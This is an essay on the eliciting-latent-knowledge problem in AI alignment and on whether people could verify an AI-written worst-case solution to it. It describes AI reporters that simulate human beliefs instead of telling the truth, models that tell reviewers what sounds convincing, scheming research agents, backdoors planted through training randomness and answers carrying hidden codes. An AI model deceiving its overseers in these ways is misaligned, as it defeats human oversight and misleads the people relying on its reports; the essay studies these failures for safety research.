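# Checking AI-produced research on eliciting latent knowledge in the worst case

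## The problem and the plan to hand it to AI systems

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that the people overseeing it cannot check for themselves. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the theoretical research group Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem its name and its standard example. Christiano, Cotra and Xu sought an unusually strong solution, a training method that gets honest answers from a model however the model works internally. They considered a series of candidate methods and found none that met this standard.

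Some researchers now expect AI systems to do much of the remaining work on problems like ELK. If they are right, people will eventually have to decide whether an AI-written solution is correct. The hope of handing over the research therefore depends both on whether AI systems can find a solution and on whether people can tell that they have found one.

### The vault and the diamond

The standard example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. Its designers can watch the room through a camera, but the building has far too many sensors and actuators to operate by hand, so they build an AI system to do it. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People rate predicted videos by whether the diamond looks safe. A second model learns to imitate these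 ratings, and a search procedure looks through many action sequences for one whose predicted video the second model rates highly.

This procedure optimises how the video looks, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or that corrupts the camera, rates just as well as a plan that stops the thief. In a simple example from the blogger Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the rater sees a diamond and approves, and training pushes the system towards helping thieves do this. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might get round those too, and partly because they disliked the idea of an arms race between the designers and their own security system.

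Yet the predictor already contains the missing fact, in a sense. Suppose a sequence of actions corrupts the camera so that it shows a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show. The corruption must then figure somewhere in the computation that produced the forecast, even though it appears nowhere in the video. This information is the "latent knowledge" in the problem's name. If the raters could ask whether the diamond is really in the room and get an answer drawn from that computation, they could reject every tampering plan without understanding how any of them worked.

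So the designers add a reporter, a trained component that answers questions in ordinary language using the predictor's internal state. To train it, they need questions with known answers. They let a weak AI run the vault for a while, whose attempts at tampering are so clumsy that anyone watching can see what happened, and have people label those scenes. The designers hope that a reporter that answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

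### Two reporters with the same score

At least two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator answers from the predictor's latent knowledge. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the points the diamond occupies and checks whether they lie inside the vault. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from them.

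Human labels cannot separate the two reporters. Let *x* be a scene and the actions taken in it, *q* a question, *K*(*x*, *q*) the answer that follows from the predictor's knowledge, and *H*(*x*, *q*) the answer a person would give after watching. The direct translator outputs *K* and the human simulator outputs *H*. Training compares each reporter's answers with human labels, which are *H* by construction, so the human simulator's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is zero on any dataset labeled this way. The direct translator's loss is also zero if *K* = *H* on every training example, which the designers arranged by choosing easy scenes.

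More data of the same sort makes no difference. Labelling mistakes make matters worse, because *K* and *H* then differ and the label equals *H*, so training favours the human simulator. The exercise was meant for scenes in which a capable system tampers with the camera in a way no person could detect. In those scenes, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

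Something other than the labels has to determine which reporter training produces. Neural network training tends to find some solutions before others that fit the data equally well, and this tendency might favour the direct translator. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so reading off the result may be the most natural way to answer. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible on its face but declined to rely on it.

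### What counts as a solution

They declined because they were after a worst-case solution, meaning a method that works in every scenario one can coherently describe, and not only in the models that someone has tested. Under this standard a scenario counts against a method unless it is logically inconsistent or physically impossible. Its probability does not matter. Christiano and colleagues mostly imagine, for instance, a predictor that reasons with one enormous Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which, with probabilities attached. They do not believe that real neural networks look like this. But a predictor *could* work this way, so a method that yields a human simulator in that case has failed. (They add that it would be odd for a good method to break just because the predictor was tidy, and that messy real models probably do something similar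 in places.)

Christiano's earlier essay *My research methodology* words the standard slightly differently, requiring that no plausible story remain about how the method goes badly wrong. Ruling out "plausible" stories is a weaker requirement than ruling out "coherent" ones, though the essay sets a very low threshold for plausibility.

The method has to be competitive, meaning that the honest system should need only slightly more computation than the ordinary one and do its original job about as well. Without this requirement, the problem could be solved trivially by building a feeble system. The questions also have to be narrow, with answers that are plainly right or wrong, or the standard would be hopeless to meet. Whether a thief has switched the diamond for a fake is a fair question. The standard excludes cases such as someone replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years,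 because people might reasonably disagree about whether it is still the same diamond.

The ELK report also contains a practical recipe for someone who had to cope with a powerful AI at short notice. They would train many reporters, with different data and different penalties on complexity and computing time, and reject any plan if even one reporter flagged tampering. Christiano and colleagues thought this might well work in practice on the more straightforward cases, but expected it almost certainly to fail for models large enough that training had produced optimisation processes inside the network. If an engineer ran the recipe on every model available today and it caught every planted theft, it would be well worth using, but it would still not be a worst-case solution, because the tests would cover only models that already exist.

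Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution that works in the worst case because they feared that a method suited to human-level AI might stop working soon after AI passed that level, with little warning and no time to invent another. They also thought this harder goal might be easier to work on. A theorist can reject many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and can study failures that today's models are too weak to exhibit.

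Experiments were still needed. Christiano and colleagues describe the goal as a method that appears to work on paper and is then ready for testing, and *My research methodology* predicts that the applied work will eventually exceed the theory by orders of magnitude. The same essay expects convincing arguments, plus some years in which people look for a failure story without finding one, rather than a literal proof of safety. On this account, people judging a proposed solution might find that even a genuine one arrives as an argument that has so far survived attack.

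Nobody knows whether a solution exists. Christiano put the chance that worst-case ELK is solvable at perhaps 50%. In 2021, the approach that most excited the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent, in the hope that honest and dishonest reporters would be consistent for different reasons. ARC's later agenda includes a closely related idea as a tool for noticing when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody has turned that hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly set aside for now.

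### The bootstrapping argument

Christiano and colleagues observed that people who are optimistic about alignment tend to believe one of two things about ELK. Some think it will be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent systems. Others accept that it will be a real problem for superintelligent systems but think we can rely for a while on weaker ones, trained on work that breaks down into pieces humans can follow. On this view, the weaker systems can then help, for example by solving alignment themselves.

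The second belief has since become something like a research programme. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued that it would be enough to build a system that lets us bootstrap better alignment techniques, rather than solve alignment once and for all. A year later, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever with a four-year deadline. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) summarises the team's plan as building a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and using it to solve the rest of the problem.

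*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a programme would run. Developers first build agents that can do experimental alignment work and confirm that they are not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). These agents then help assemble the evidence that the next generation is not scheming either, and humans delegate more of the research with each generation. Once the agents outperform people at all the relevant tasks, they take over primary responsibility for the research. Developers hope that each step up in capability stays small enough for the current agent to handle.

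Applied to ELK, the argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Methods that have passed experimental tests are enough to keep the first very capable systems from sabotaging the research they do.
2. A worst-case solution to ELK exists, and those systems are good enough at research to find it.
3. They find it before anyone builds systems too capable for the methods in premise 1.
4. People can recognise a correct solution when AI systems produce it, and can tell it from one that is merely convincing. *(This is the premise under examination.)*
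5. Developers then apply the solution to the stronger systems that need it.

If all five hold, nobody has to solve worst-case ELK by hand before powerful AI arrives.

Some recent evidence supports the early premises. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, now at Anthropic, reports that fairly simple changes to training data reduced one family of misbehaviour in the company's models to essentially zero, as measured by automated audits he calls very imperfect. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. For each problem, the best method also improved on the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. On the seven problems for which experienced human researchers had offered ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea,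 though the humans could not revise theirs after seeing results.

I think very little of this carries over to premise 4, and Chen and colleagues clearly explain why.

The researchers chose problems that public benchmarks can score, and they cite eliciting a model's latent knowledge (ELK) as an example of the other kind, which is hard to supervise. In their experiment, they used an objective score to judge whether a fix worked. No benchmark can provide such a score for a worst-case solution to ELK, because a benchmark tests only some cases and the solution is claimed to work in all of them.

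Leike supports premise 4 by arguing that a human-level automated researcher works in the human researchers' own field, so "we'll be able to read and understand" what it is doing. That seems right for much of alignment research. It is less reassuring for a problem that human experts have worked on without solving, because a successful system must have found something they missed. A person can also understand every line of a proposed training method and still miss the scenario in which it fails.

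Leike concedes part of this, calling automated alignment research a hard fuzzy task, meaning a hard task without clear criteria for a good result. Anthropic's team made little progress on such tasks despite spending a good part of 2025 on them. Leike responds that researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas, including eliciting abilities from models without human supervision. But those measurements require tasks whose answers the experimenters can obtain some other way, and ELK is hardest when nobody can obtain the answers.

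In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual research from experiments and mathematics, which both have strong, well-established methods of evaluation. People must judge conceptual research by "just thinking about it", as they do in philosophy or futurism, where the record of consensus and clear progress is much weaker. An argument that a training method works in every coherent scenario is conceptual research, at least until someone makes it precise enough to prove. In the discussion of *Automation collapse*, a forum post on automated safety research, one participant said that there are no well-developed arguments that people can recognise correct automated safety work.

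A failure of premise 4 would also be harder to notice at the time than a failure of the others. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the agents and their human colleagues find no solution, everyone knows it and can hold off. But if the work contains a serious error that no one detects, the developers go ahead, believing they have succeeded.

### Asking the system about its own solution

Asking an AI system whether its own solution to ELK is sound is itself a case of ELK. Suppose a model proposes a method for training honest reporters, and a reviewer asks whether it knows of any scenario in which the method would produce a human simulator. The model may well know of one, and the reviewer wants an answer based on that knowledge. But a model that has learned to say what reviewers find convincing would give the same answer as an honest model where reviewers could have spotted the flaw unaided,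 and a different answer where they could not. This is the same problem as in the vault example, with "the method is sound" in place of "the diamond is in the room".

Applying the new method to the model that invented it does not help, because only someone who already trusted the method would trust the answer it elicited.

The same difficulty affects the research itself, even before anyone asks a question about it. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected to the original proposal on the grounds that optimising for alignment strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. The essay *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* argues more generally that if the AI researcher is smarter than you, and you do not yet know how to align AI, you cannot trust that its work is good.

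A fair reply is that the reviewer only needs a method that gets the truth out of this model, not out of every conceivable model. According to premise 1, tested methods can keep this model honest enough. Perhaps they can, but then the model's assurance is only as reliable as the tests behind premise 1. The argument also no longer uses premise 4, because the reviewer is trusting the solution's author rather than recognising that the solution is correct.

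## Separating a proposed solution into claims that can be checked

A reviewer who does not want to rely on the model's own assessment of its solution has to judge the solution by its content. The reviewer cannot realistically test the headline claim, that some training method gets honest answers from any predictor, directly. But the argument for it will consist of smaller claims, and some of those will be ordinary mathematical or empirical claims. A sensible first step is therefore to split the argument into these claims and identify what sort of evidence would settle each one.

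Suppose an AI system proposes to solve ELK by penalising the reporter for the time it takes to answer. Christiano and colleagues analysed a method of this kind. The intuition is that a human simulator has to run through a person's whole model of the world even for a single question, while a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. If the lookup is quicker, a time penalty should steer training towards the direct translator.

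### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts research into three classes by how people evaluate it. In the class he calls "number go up", they mainly check whether a clear metric improved. His standard example is a language model's error in predicting internet text. Some alignment research also fits this class. For example, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic scored their agents' training methods by "safety headroom closed", the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method removes. A method that raises a score from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes 75% of the headroom, and people can see that without understanding the method.

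In normal science, the questions are fuzzier, such as whether an experiment was good and whether its interpretation fits the other data, but people have answered them well enough to make a lot of clear progress. Carlsmith credits this progress to experiments, which keep correcting ideas, and formal methods, which let people check reasoning. He counts mathematics as normal science because people have a decent record of telling whether a proof is correct, even without a computer. Fields that lack experiments or formal methods look weaker. Economists, for instance, often cannot run controlled experiments. Experiments on AI models look rather good by this measure, since researchers can inspect and alter any part of a network and repeat the experiment quickly.

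That leaves conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal methods can help much by the time people have to act. Whether research is conceptual in this sense depends on the tools reviewers have for checking it, regardless of how much insight it took. Carlsmith does not count Einstein's theory of relativity, though it was a major conceptual breakthrough, because it came with predictions and mathematics. The classification can also change over time. Some arguments about deceptive AI were purely theoretical until more capable models made it possible to test those arguments.

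Carlsmith lists the ELK agenda as conceptual research. That seems right for the agenda as a whole, but any particular proposal will mix conceptual claims with other kinds, so it helps to separate them.

Carlsmith also sets a lower bar than an ELK reviewer needs. He wants evaluation good enough to get AI systems to produce research that matches the best human work, and he notes that philosophers often agree on which work is good while disagreeing about the answers. Someone about to rely on a worst-case solution needs the answer to be right, and even a brilliant paper fails to solve the problem if it overlooks one scenario.

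One commenter on the essay thought the three classes were a distraction, because all that matters is whether progress is easy or hard to verify. Carlsmith agreed that this is what ultimately matters, but he wanted to know what *makes* something easy or hard to verify, and he thinks experiments and formal methods are among the biggest factors. His approach is more useful to reviewers because it identifies what a hard-to-verify part needs, such as a proof, so they know what to do next.

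### The time penalty in five parts

For a reporter *r*, let *a*(*r*) be its average error against the human labels and *T*(*r*) the average time it takes to answer. Training with a time penalty minimises

*L*(*r*) = *a*(*r*) + *λT*(*r*),

where *λ* sets how much time matters compared with accuracy. The proposal to solve ELK this way contains at least five claims.

| Part | Claim | What would settle it |
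|---|---|---|
| Definition | An honest reporter never gives an answer that the predictor clearly knows to be worse than another | Nothing formal; people judge whether this is what they meant |
| Mathematical claim | Of all possible reporters, the direct translator has the lowest *L* | A proof |
| Cost claim | The honest system costs little more than the ordinary one | Measurement, plus a bound for larger models |
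| Empirical premise | Training real networks finds a reporter close to the lowest *L* | Experiments |
| Coverage claim | No coherent scenario defeats the method | One counterexample refutes it; otherwise people judge |

The mathematical claim looks the most tractable. If the labels are correct and the scenes easy, both reporters have *a* = 0, so the direct translator *D* has a lower *L* than the human simulator *H* exactly when *T*(*D*) < *T*(*H*). A mathematician can try to prove this inequality between running times, given a precise description of the predictor, of human reasoning and of what counts as a step. The inequality isn't obviously true. If the predictor tracks 10<sup>13</sup> variables, an honest answer to almost any question may involve consulting a great many of them, which takes a long time even if each operation is quick. On the other hand, the predictor has already done the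 hard inference, and the direct translator may be able to reuse it. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to the simple version of the claim, but left open whether cleverly chosen training data could make the claim hold.

A reviewer should also check whether the proof supports the word "lowest". Comparing *D* with *H* shows only which of those two is faster, and a third reporter (say, a human simulator with some good shortcuts) might be faster than both. An AI system's proof that *T*(*D*) < *T*(*H*) could therefore be correct and still not prove the claim in the table.

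The claim about overhead restates the requirement that the method be competitive, which Christiano and colleagues apply to both training and the finished system. Engineers can measure both overheads on any model they have the resources to train twice, with and without the method. But the claim also covers larger models. Suppose the overhead is 3% at one size and doubles with every tenfold increase. A model a million times larger would then have an overhead of 192%, so it would need nearly three times the ordinary resources. The reviewer therefore also needs a mathematical argument about how the overhead grows.

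The empirical premise is needed because a theorem about the minimum of *L* doesn't help if training stops somewhere else. Experimenters can test the premise by training reporters with different values of *λ*, at least on models where they already know the hidden facts. A competent engineer could catch some mistakes here in an afternoon. For example, the ELK report warns alongside its pseudocode that the penalty works only if the reporter's parameters control how long it spends on a question. In a network that performs the same fixed sequence of operations on every input, both reporters take equally long, so the penalty has no effect.

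Other mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose a larger *λ* produces faster reporters that read fewer of the predictor's internal variables. Reporters that look up the truth could produce this result, but so could human simulators that use shortcuts, so the result wouldn't show which kind they are. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gave a similar example from biology, in which two figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb a neurotransmitter differed about tenfold. The commenter attributed the difference to a mistaken assumption about what one of the measurements measured. Carlsmith replied that coming up with such a suspicion takes conceptual thinking, but that people can test it once someone has stated it. That seems right, and it is a good reason to leave this part of the proposal in normal science.

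Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of what a model knows, and they do not expect one until somebody solves the problem. Instead, they list signs that a model knows the answer to a question: the question is about something concrete in the world, the model understands the words, and some feature of its computation tracks the relevant fact and improves its predictions by doing so. They do not know how to test for these signs in an arbitrary model, and they leave the final decision to human judgement.

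A definition of what the model knows matters more for accepting a proposal than for rejecting one. The methods in the ELK report fail in scenarios where the model clearly knows the right answer, so reviewers can see the failure without a definition. A better method would fail only in less clear cases, if it failed at all, and reviewers would then have to argue about what the model knew and which answers were wrong.

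The same report gives a pair of examples. Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says seven because tiny machines in his brain nudged him towards it. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the reporter's explanation, since people have no better account of such choices themselves. But if Bob names Paris as the capital of France after a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembered this, "he learned it in school" is a wrong answer. Most people would probably agree with both verdicts, but they could not reach either one by proof or experiment.

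The coverage claim also depends on judgement, but for a different reason. Each scenario may be clear, but nobody has a complete list of them. ARC has described some features that make ELK especially hard, such as an arbitrarily severe mismatch between the AI's concepts and people's (Alignment Research Center, *Prizes for ELK proposals*). Even if a mathematician proved that a method works for every predictor with the listed features, somebody would still have to judge whether the list leaves anything out.

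People also have to decide which scenarios are fair. In judging proposals, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was willing to suppose that the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, which would defeat a plain time penalty. A defender of the penalty might try to show that this cannot happen under the right training data, and the reviewer would then have to decide whose argument was better. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, its judges "had to make many fuzzy judgment calls", though they had spent longer on the problem than almost anyone.

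### Is checking easier than producing?

People who expect reviewers to cope with all this often argue that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Leike makes this case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He points out that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP, which roughly means that for some problems, a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. He adds that football crowds can tell who is winning, and that shoppers can compare phones they could never build. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, where filling in the grid takes a lot of trial and error but checking a finished one is trivial.

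His evidence from academic research is closer to this problem. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps a thousand hours, while reviewing it takes twelve, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept them, and 94% of the time on accepting the top-rated ones.

Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would still agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections, so 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks. Both committees can also miss the same error, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. Leike claims only that the principle holds for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, which is very different from writing one that is correct in every coherent scenario.

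He also gives exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. When Leike brought up signatures again in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, someone in the audience pointed out that digital signatures are very hard to produce without the secret key, but anyone can verify them. They are easy to check because people designed them to be. Perhaps a reviewer can likewise insist on a solution in an easily checked form and send back anything else.

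The halting problem is an apparent counterexample to the principle that checking work is easier than producing it. Anyone can write a program that obviously stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Defenders of the principle reply that nobody has to check every program, because a reviewer who receives an obscure one can ask for a clearer one. This works for programs because clear ones exist, but nobody knows whether ELK has a worst-case solution that people can follow. A reviewer who rejected everything obscure might therefore reject the only correct solution.

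John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is more sceptical about people's ability to check things. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces much of his disagreement with Christiano to whether verification is generally easy. He uses his keyboard, desk chair and refrigerator as examples, and expects that if he researched one of them in depth, he would usually find it was bad in some way he had not noticed when he bought it. If people cannot reliably judge the products they buy, delegating alignment research looks rash.

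Checking a solution to ELK can be easier than finding one and still be too hard. Even a bad refrigerator is easier to find fault with than to improve on from scratch, but the bootstrapping argument needs the stronger claim that people can check this particular solution well enough to rely on it when a great deal is at stake. Comparing the effort of checking with the effort of finding cannot establish that. If finding a solution took ten thousand expert-years and checking it took a hundred, checking would be much easier, but a reviewer with three months would still not have enough time.

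*Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* contains two caveats that are a particular problem here. The first is that work designed to mislead may be much harder to check. For example, someone can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this would approve the code. The second is that reviewers may have to judge code without running it, in which case rewriting the program could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. The time penalty could face both problems if the AI system supplied the training code along with the argument. Hidden flaws could appear even if the AI system did not intend to mislead, since Bowkis and colleagues expect optimisation to concentrate an AI agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

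Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, purely human research would be in trouble too, because anyone who found a solution would be unable to convince anybody else. Carlsmith answers part of this by pointing out that people who evaluate a colleague's work usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system. But Leike's own essay suggests that human research may already be in some trouble. He writes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given conceptual piece is real progress.

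So the principle seems to work well for the proof, the cost measurements and the experiments, and rather badly for the definition and the coverage claim. For fuzzy tasks, Leike suggests in the later *Alignment is not solved* that developers could train models on examples of good research taste or let them try lots of things. Trying lots of things should help with the empirical premise, because developers can test which attempt worked, but it is hard to see how it would help anyone decide what counts as knowing.

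### What the document leaves out

The reviewer has examined only the claims that somebody wrote down, even if the proof is correct, the overhead is low, the experiments come out as predicted, people are happy with the definition, and nobody can think of a counterexample.

Another objection in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay is about asking a language model whether an analysis is missing something important. You can usually verify that an omission it names is real, but if it answers that the analysis looks good, you cannot verify that nothing is missing.

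The calculation for the time penalty has an omission of this kind, because it set *a* = 0 for both reporters and so assumed that every label is correct. Let *ε* be the fraction of training questions on which the human label differs from what the predictor knows, and let *c* be the loss for each wrong answer. The human simulator reproduces the mistakes, so its total loss is still *λT*(*H*). The direct translator's loss rises to *cε* + *λT*(*D*). It therefore has the lower loss only if

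*ε* < *λ*(*T*(*H*) − *T*(*D*)) / *c*.

With *λ* = 0.1, *c* = 1 and a saving of 0.05 time units per answer, the limit is 0.005. If people mislabel more than one scene in 200, training favours the human simulator, even though the theorem about running times is still true.

Christiano and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix. They consider a case where the labels can contain no more than one error in a billion, and suggest finding the few examples that most influence the reporter, then relabelling them carefully or discarding them. A reviewer who had read the appendix would ask about labelling errors straight away. Other reviewers might see no problem, because the five claims are all well supported.

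Carlsmith was not persuaded that omissions make alignment research special, provided the AI system is not deliberately holding things back. He compared it to asking an AI system for a new network design that makes training more efficient, where people can test the design they get without knowing which better ones the system failed to mention. The comparison works for a design, because it still works even if a more efficient one was overlooked, but an overlooked scenario can make a worst-case solution false.

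## Searching for counterexamples

A single overlooked scenario can make a worst-case claim false, so a reviewer has good reason to look for one. Christiano and colleagues describe their procedure for doing this as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" tries to describe a world in which that training produces a human simulator. One person can play both parts. When an AI system hands over a finished solution, it has already played the builder, so the reviewer has to play the breaker.

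### The builder and the breaker

A round of the game goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a possible world in which the method might fail.
3. The builder says which reporter they hope training will find in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might find instead.
5. The builder tries to show that the breaker's story falls apart, either by asking for more detail until a contradiction turns up or by arguing that training would find the good reporter after all.

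If the builder succeeds at step 5, the breaker needs a new test case. Otherwise the builder goes back to step 1 with a new or revised method.

A test case has to specify how the predictor works inside and how people answer the training questions, but it can omit unrelated details such as who is president. The breaker also has to show that the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer even though the predictor has the information to answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues find this most convincing when the predictor correctly predicts an event's consequences but the reporter says the event didn't happen.

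The builder and the breaker usually stay vague, much as mathematicians leave a proof informal when they expect they could formalise it. The breaker starts by attacking a whole category of methods, and the builder adds detail only if that attack runs into difficulty. This saves a lot of work, but each side must be able to be more precise when asked. If nobody can make a vague counterexample precise, the breaker has probably claimed too much.

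The Alignment Research Center also advises breakers to assume that you get what you train for. The breaker identifies the quantity the method minimises, imagines a model that picks its answers only to minimise it, and checks whether that model would ever lie. A reviewer could start with this test on almost any proposal.

### Some proposals and how they fail

The builder might start by getting labels from someone who knows more than the people watching the video. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool a colleague who is watching, and then labels the scene truthfully.

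Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign that any of them was exploited, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates this observer now gets the label wrong, and training penalises it.

The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a far more diligent observer, one who checks for all hundred. This reporter does as well as the direct translator on the training scenes. Later, the vault's AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows. Even the diligent observer would see nothing wrong, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

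The builder can respond by giving people AI assistants who do science, so that the operator learns about transistors too. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and competent. The breaker then points out that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, may acquire some knowledge with far less compute than any process people can follow. For instance, training a model to predict how proteins fold might take much less compute than training one that can explain why they fold that way. The assistants would then run out of compute before teaching people everything the predictor knows. This counterexample works only because a solution has to be competitive, so a reviewer willing to use much more compute to get honesty might not accept it.

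The penalty on computation time fails if direct translation gets slower as the predictor grows and simulating a person doesn't. Suppose simulating a person takes a billion operations per question, and the direct translator has to read one in every thousand of the predictor's variables, at one operation each. With 10<sup>10</sup> variables, the direct translator needs only ten million operations, so the penalty favors it. With 10<sup>13</sup>, it needs ten billion, so the penalty favors simulating a person instead.

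The builder can object that simulating a person doesn't always take so little computation, because there are many problems that nobody can solve quickly, such as working out a message from its encrypted form. But both reporters might fail on an encrypted message, in which case it wouldn't separate them. The builder needs training questions that are hard to answer from the video but that the predictor has already solved. Because such questions may exist, Christiano and colleagues wrote that this counterexample left "much more hope" than the earlier ones, and I'd call that round unfinished.

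One attempt to strengthen the time penalty makes things worse. The predictor computes its video last, and the human simulator needs the video, so the builder adds a penalty for reading variables that the predictor computes late. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera, undetectably, and will take the diamond only if the rigging works. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can already infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, though it may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine either the truth or what people will believe therefore stops early, answers "safe", and receives a smaller penalty than the direct translator.

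Builders have also suggested having an AI design experiments to run afterwards, to check whether the room is what it seems. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that such an AI could propose an "experiment" that does the tampering itself, making an innocent room look suspicious. Perhaps people should therefore consider how short the incriminating experiment is, on the theory that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch.

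Suppose, though, that tampering for 10*N* + 100 steps leaves a room that takes *N* steps to expose. After 200 steps of tampering, exposure takes 10 steps, and the room looks suspicious, as it should. After 2,100 steps, exposure takes 200, while the formula allows someone to produce visible tampering from scratch in 100. The thoroughly rigged room now looks safer than an untouched one. (ARC's version stops at 1,100 steps, which by the same formula seems to give only a tie. But any reader can spot that and repair it with a bigger number.)

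### Why one counterexample is enough

A breaker can refute a worst-case claim with a single scenario in which the method fails. The reviewer can check the robber story by reading it, without running anything or estimating how common such robbers are. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the breaker either, because the story would still be a counterexample if an AI system with terrible motives had written it.

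A claim may still be false even if ten reviewers look for a counterexample and find none. Unlike a counterexample, a report of an unsuccessful search depends on trusting the searcher, since a careless search can produce the same report as a careful one.

A counterexample refutes only the method as written, which the builder can often patch. The reviewer also has to agree that its scenario is coherent, although the Alignment Research Center puts the burden on the builder to prove that it isn't.

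### The 2022 ELK prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest that provides the best available record of people judging many ELK proposals. ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 per winning proposal. An entry could win without solving ELK, but it had to handle every counterexample ARC had already listed, so that the breaker would need to specify something new about the world to defeat it. ARC reserved the top prize for an idea that it hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

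The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers 30 proposals from 25 people, 8 of whom shared $70,000. By the end of the contest, the Center had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and nobody won $50,000. It also gave 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, which brought the total to $274,000.

ARC then published the main families of proposals, covering about 90% of the entries, along with a counterexample to each family. Some of them look like this:

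| Proposal | How it fails | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a random seed and picks any story that fits the video | Honourable mention |
| Penalise reporters that help another model predict people's beliefs | Training finds a human simulator so scrambled that no other model can use it | Honourable mention |
| Reward answers that help another AI with some task | The answers carry a hidden code | Prize, if simple codes wouldn't work |
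| Penalise answers that change abruptly when the predictor's state changes slightly | The predictor stores sentences, and inserting "not" is a slight change | Prize |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | At some point a predictor adopts a new way of predicting, and simulating people is the cheapest way to cover it | Prize |

ARC hadn't expected so many entrants to converge on the same approaches, most of which it had already considered. This partly helps reviewers, because a new proposal may well belong to a known family, in which case the existing counterexample rules it out in minutes. Finding a proposal's flaw can also be quick. One researcher recalled spending about five hours learning the ELK report and then one hour coming up with both a proposal and its counterexample. But people who converge on the same proposals may also converge on the same objections,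 and all miss the same scenario.

ARC had trouble deciding whether a counterexample was new, or even fair. For example, a reporter could pass hidden information to another AI by varying its phrasing. ARC considered this so easy that it didn't count as a new assumption about the world, but hiding a code in made-up facts about, say, the dark side of the moon did count. An entrant whose proposal could only be defeated by the second kind of counterexample got at least $4,000 more. Another family of proposals let the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read, and ARC's counterexample to these had the same structure as an old one but wasn't quite the same. ARC wasn't sure whether such entries deserved a prize, and was relieved that most of them contained something else to judge. It was also unsure whether its counterexample to a method that compresses the predictor's state was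 computationally feasible.

Entrants reacted differently. In *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, the entrant agreed that hidden codes were the proposal's biggest flaw and developed a fuller version. Another entrant had proposed that people look at predicted readings from many hypothetical sensors. ARC replied with an army of tiny machines that replaces everything in the room with fakes and imitates the result of almost any experiment. If someone cracks an egg, the machines supply the sound and then the yolk. The entrant wasn't persuaded, arguing that a small enough sensor would pick up the machines before they had finished, and asked for a specific case that no set of sensors could detect. It isn't obvious who is right, and a reviewer of an AI-written solution could easily end up in a similar argument with an opponent who knows more physics than they do.

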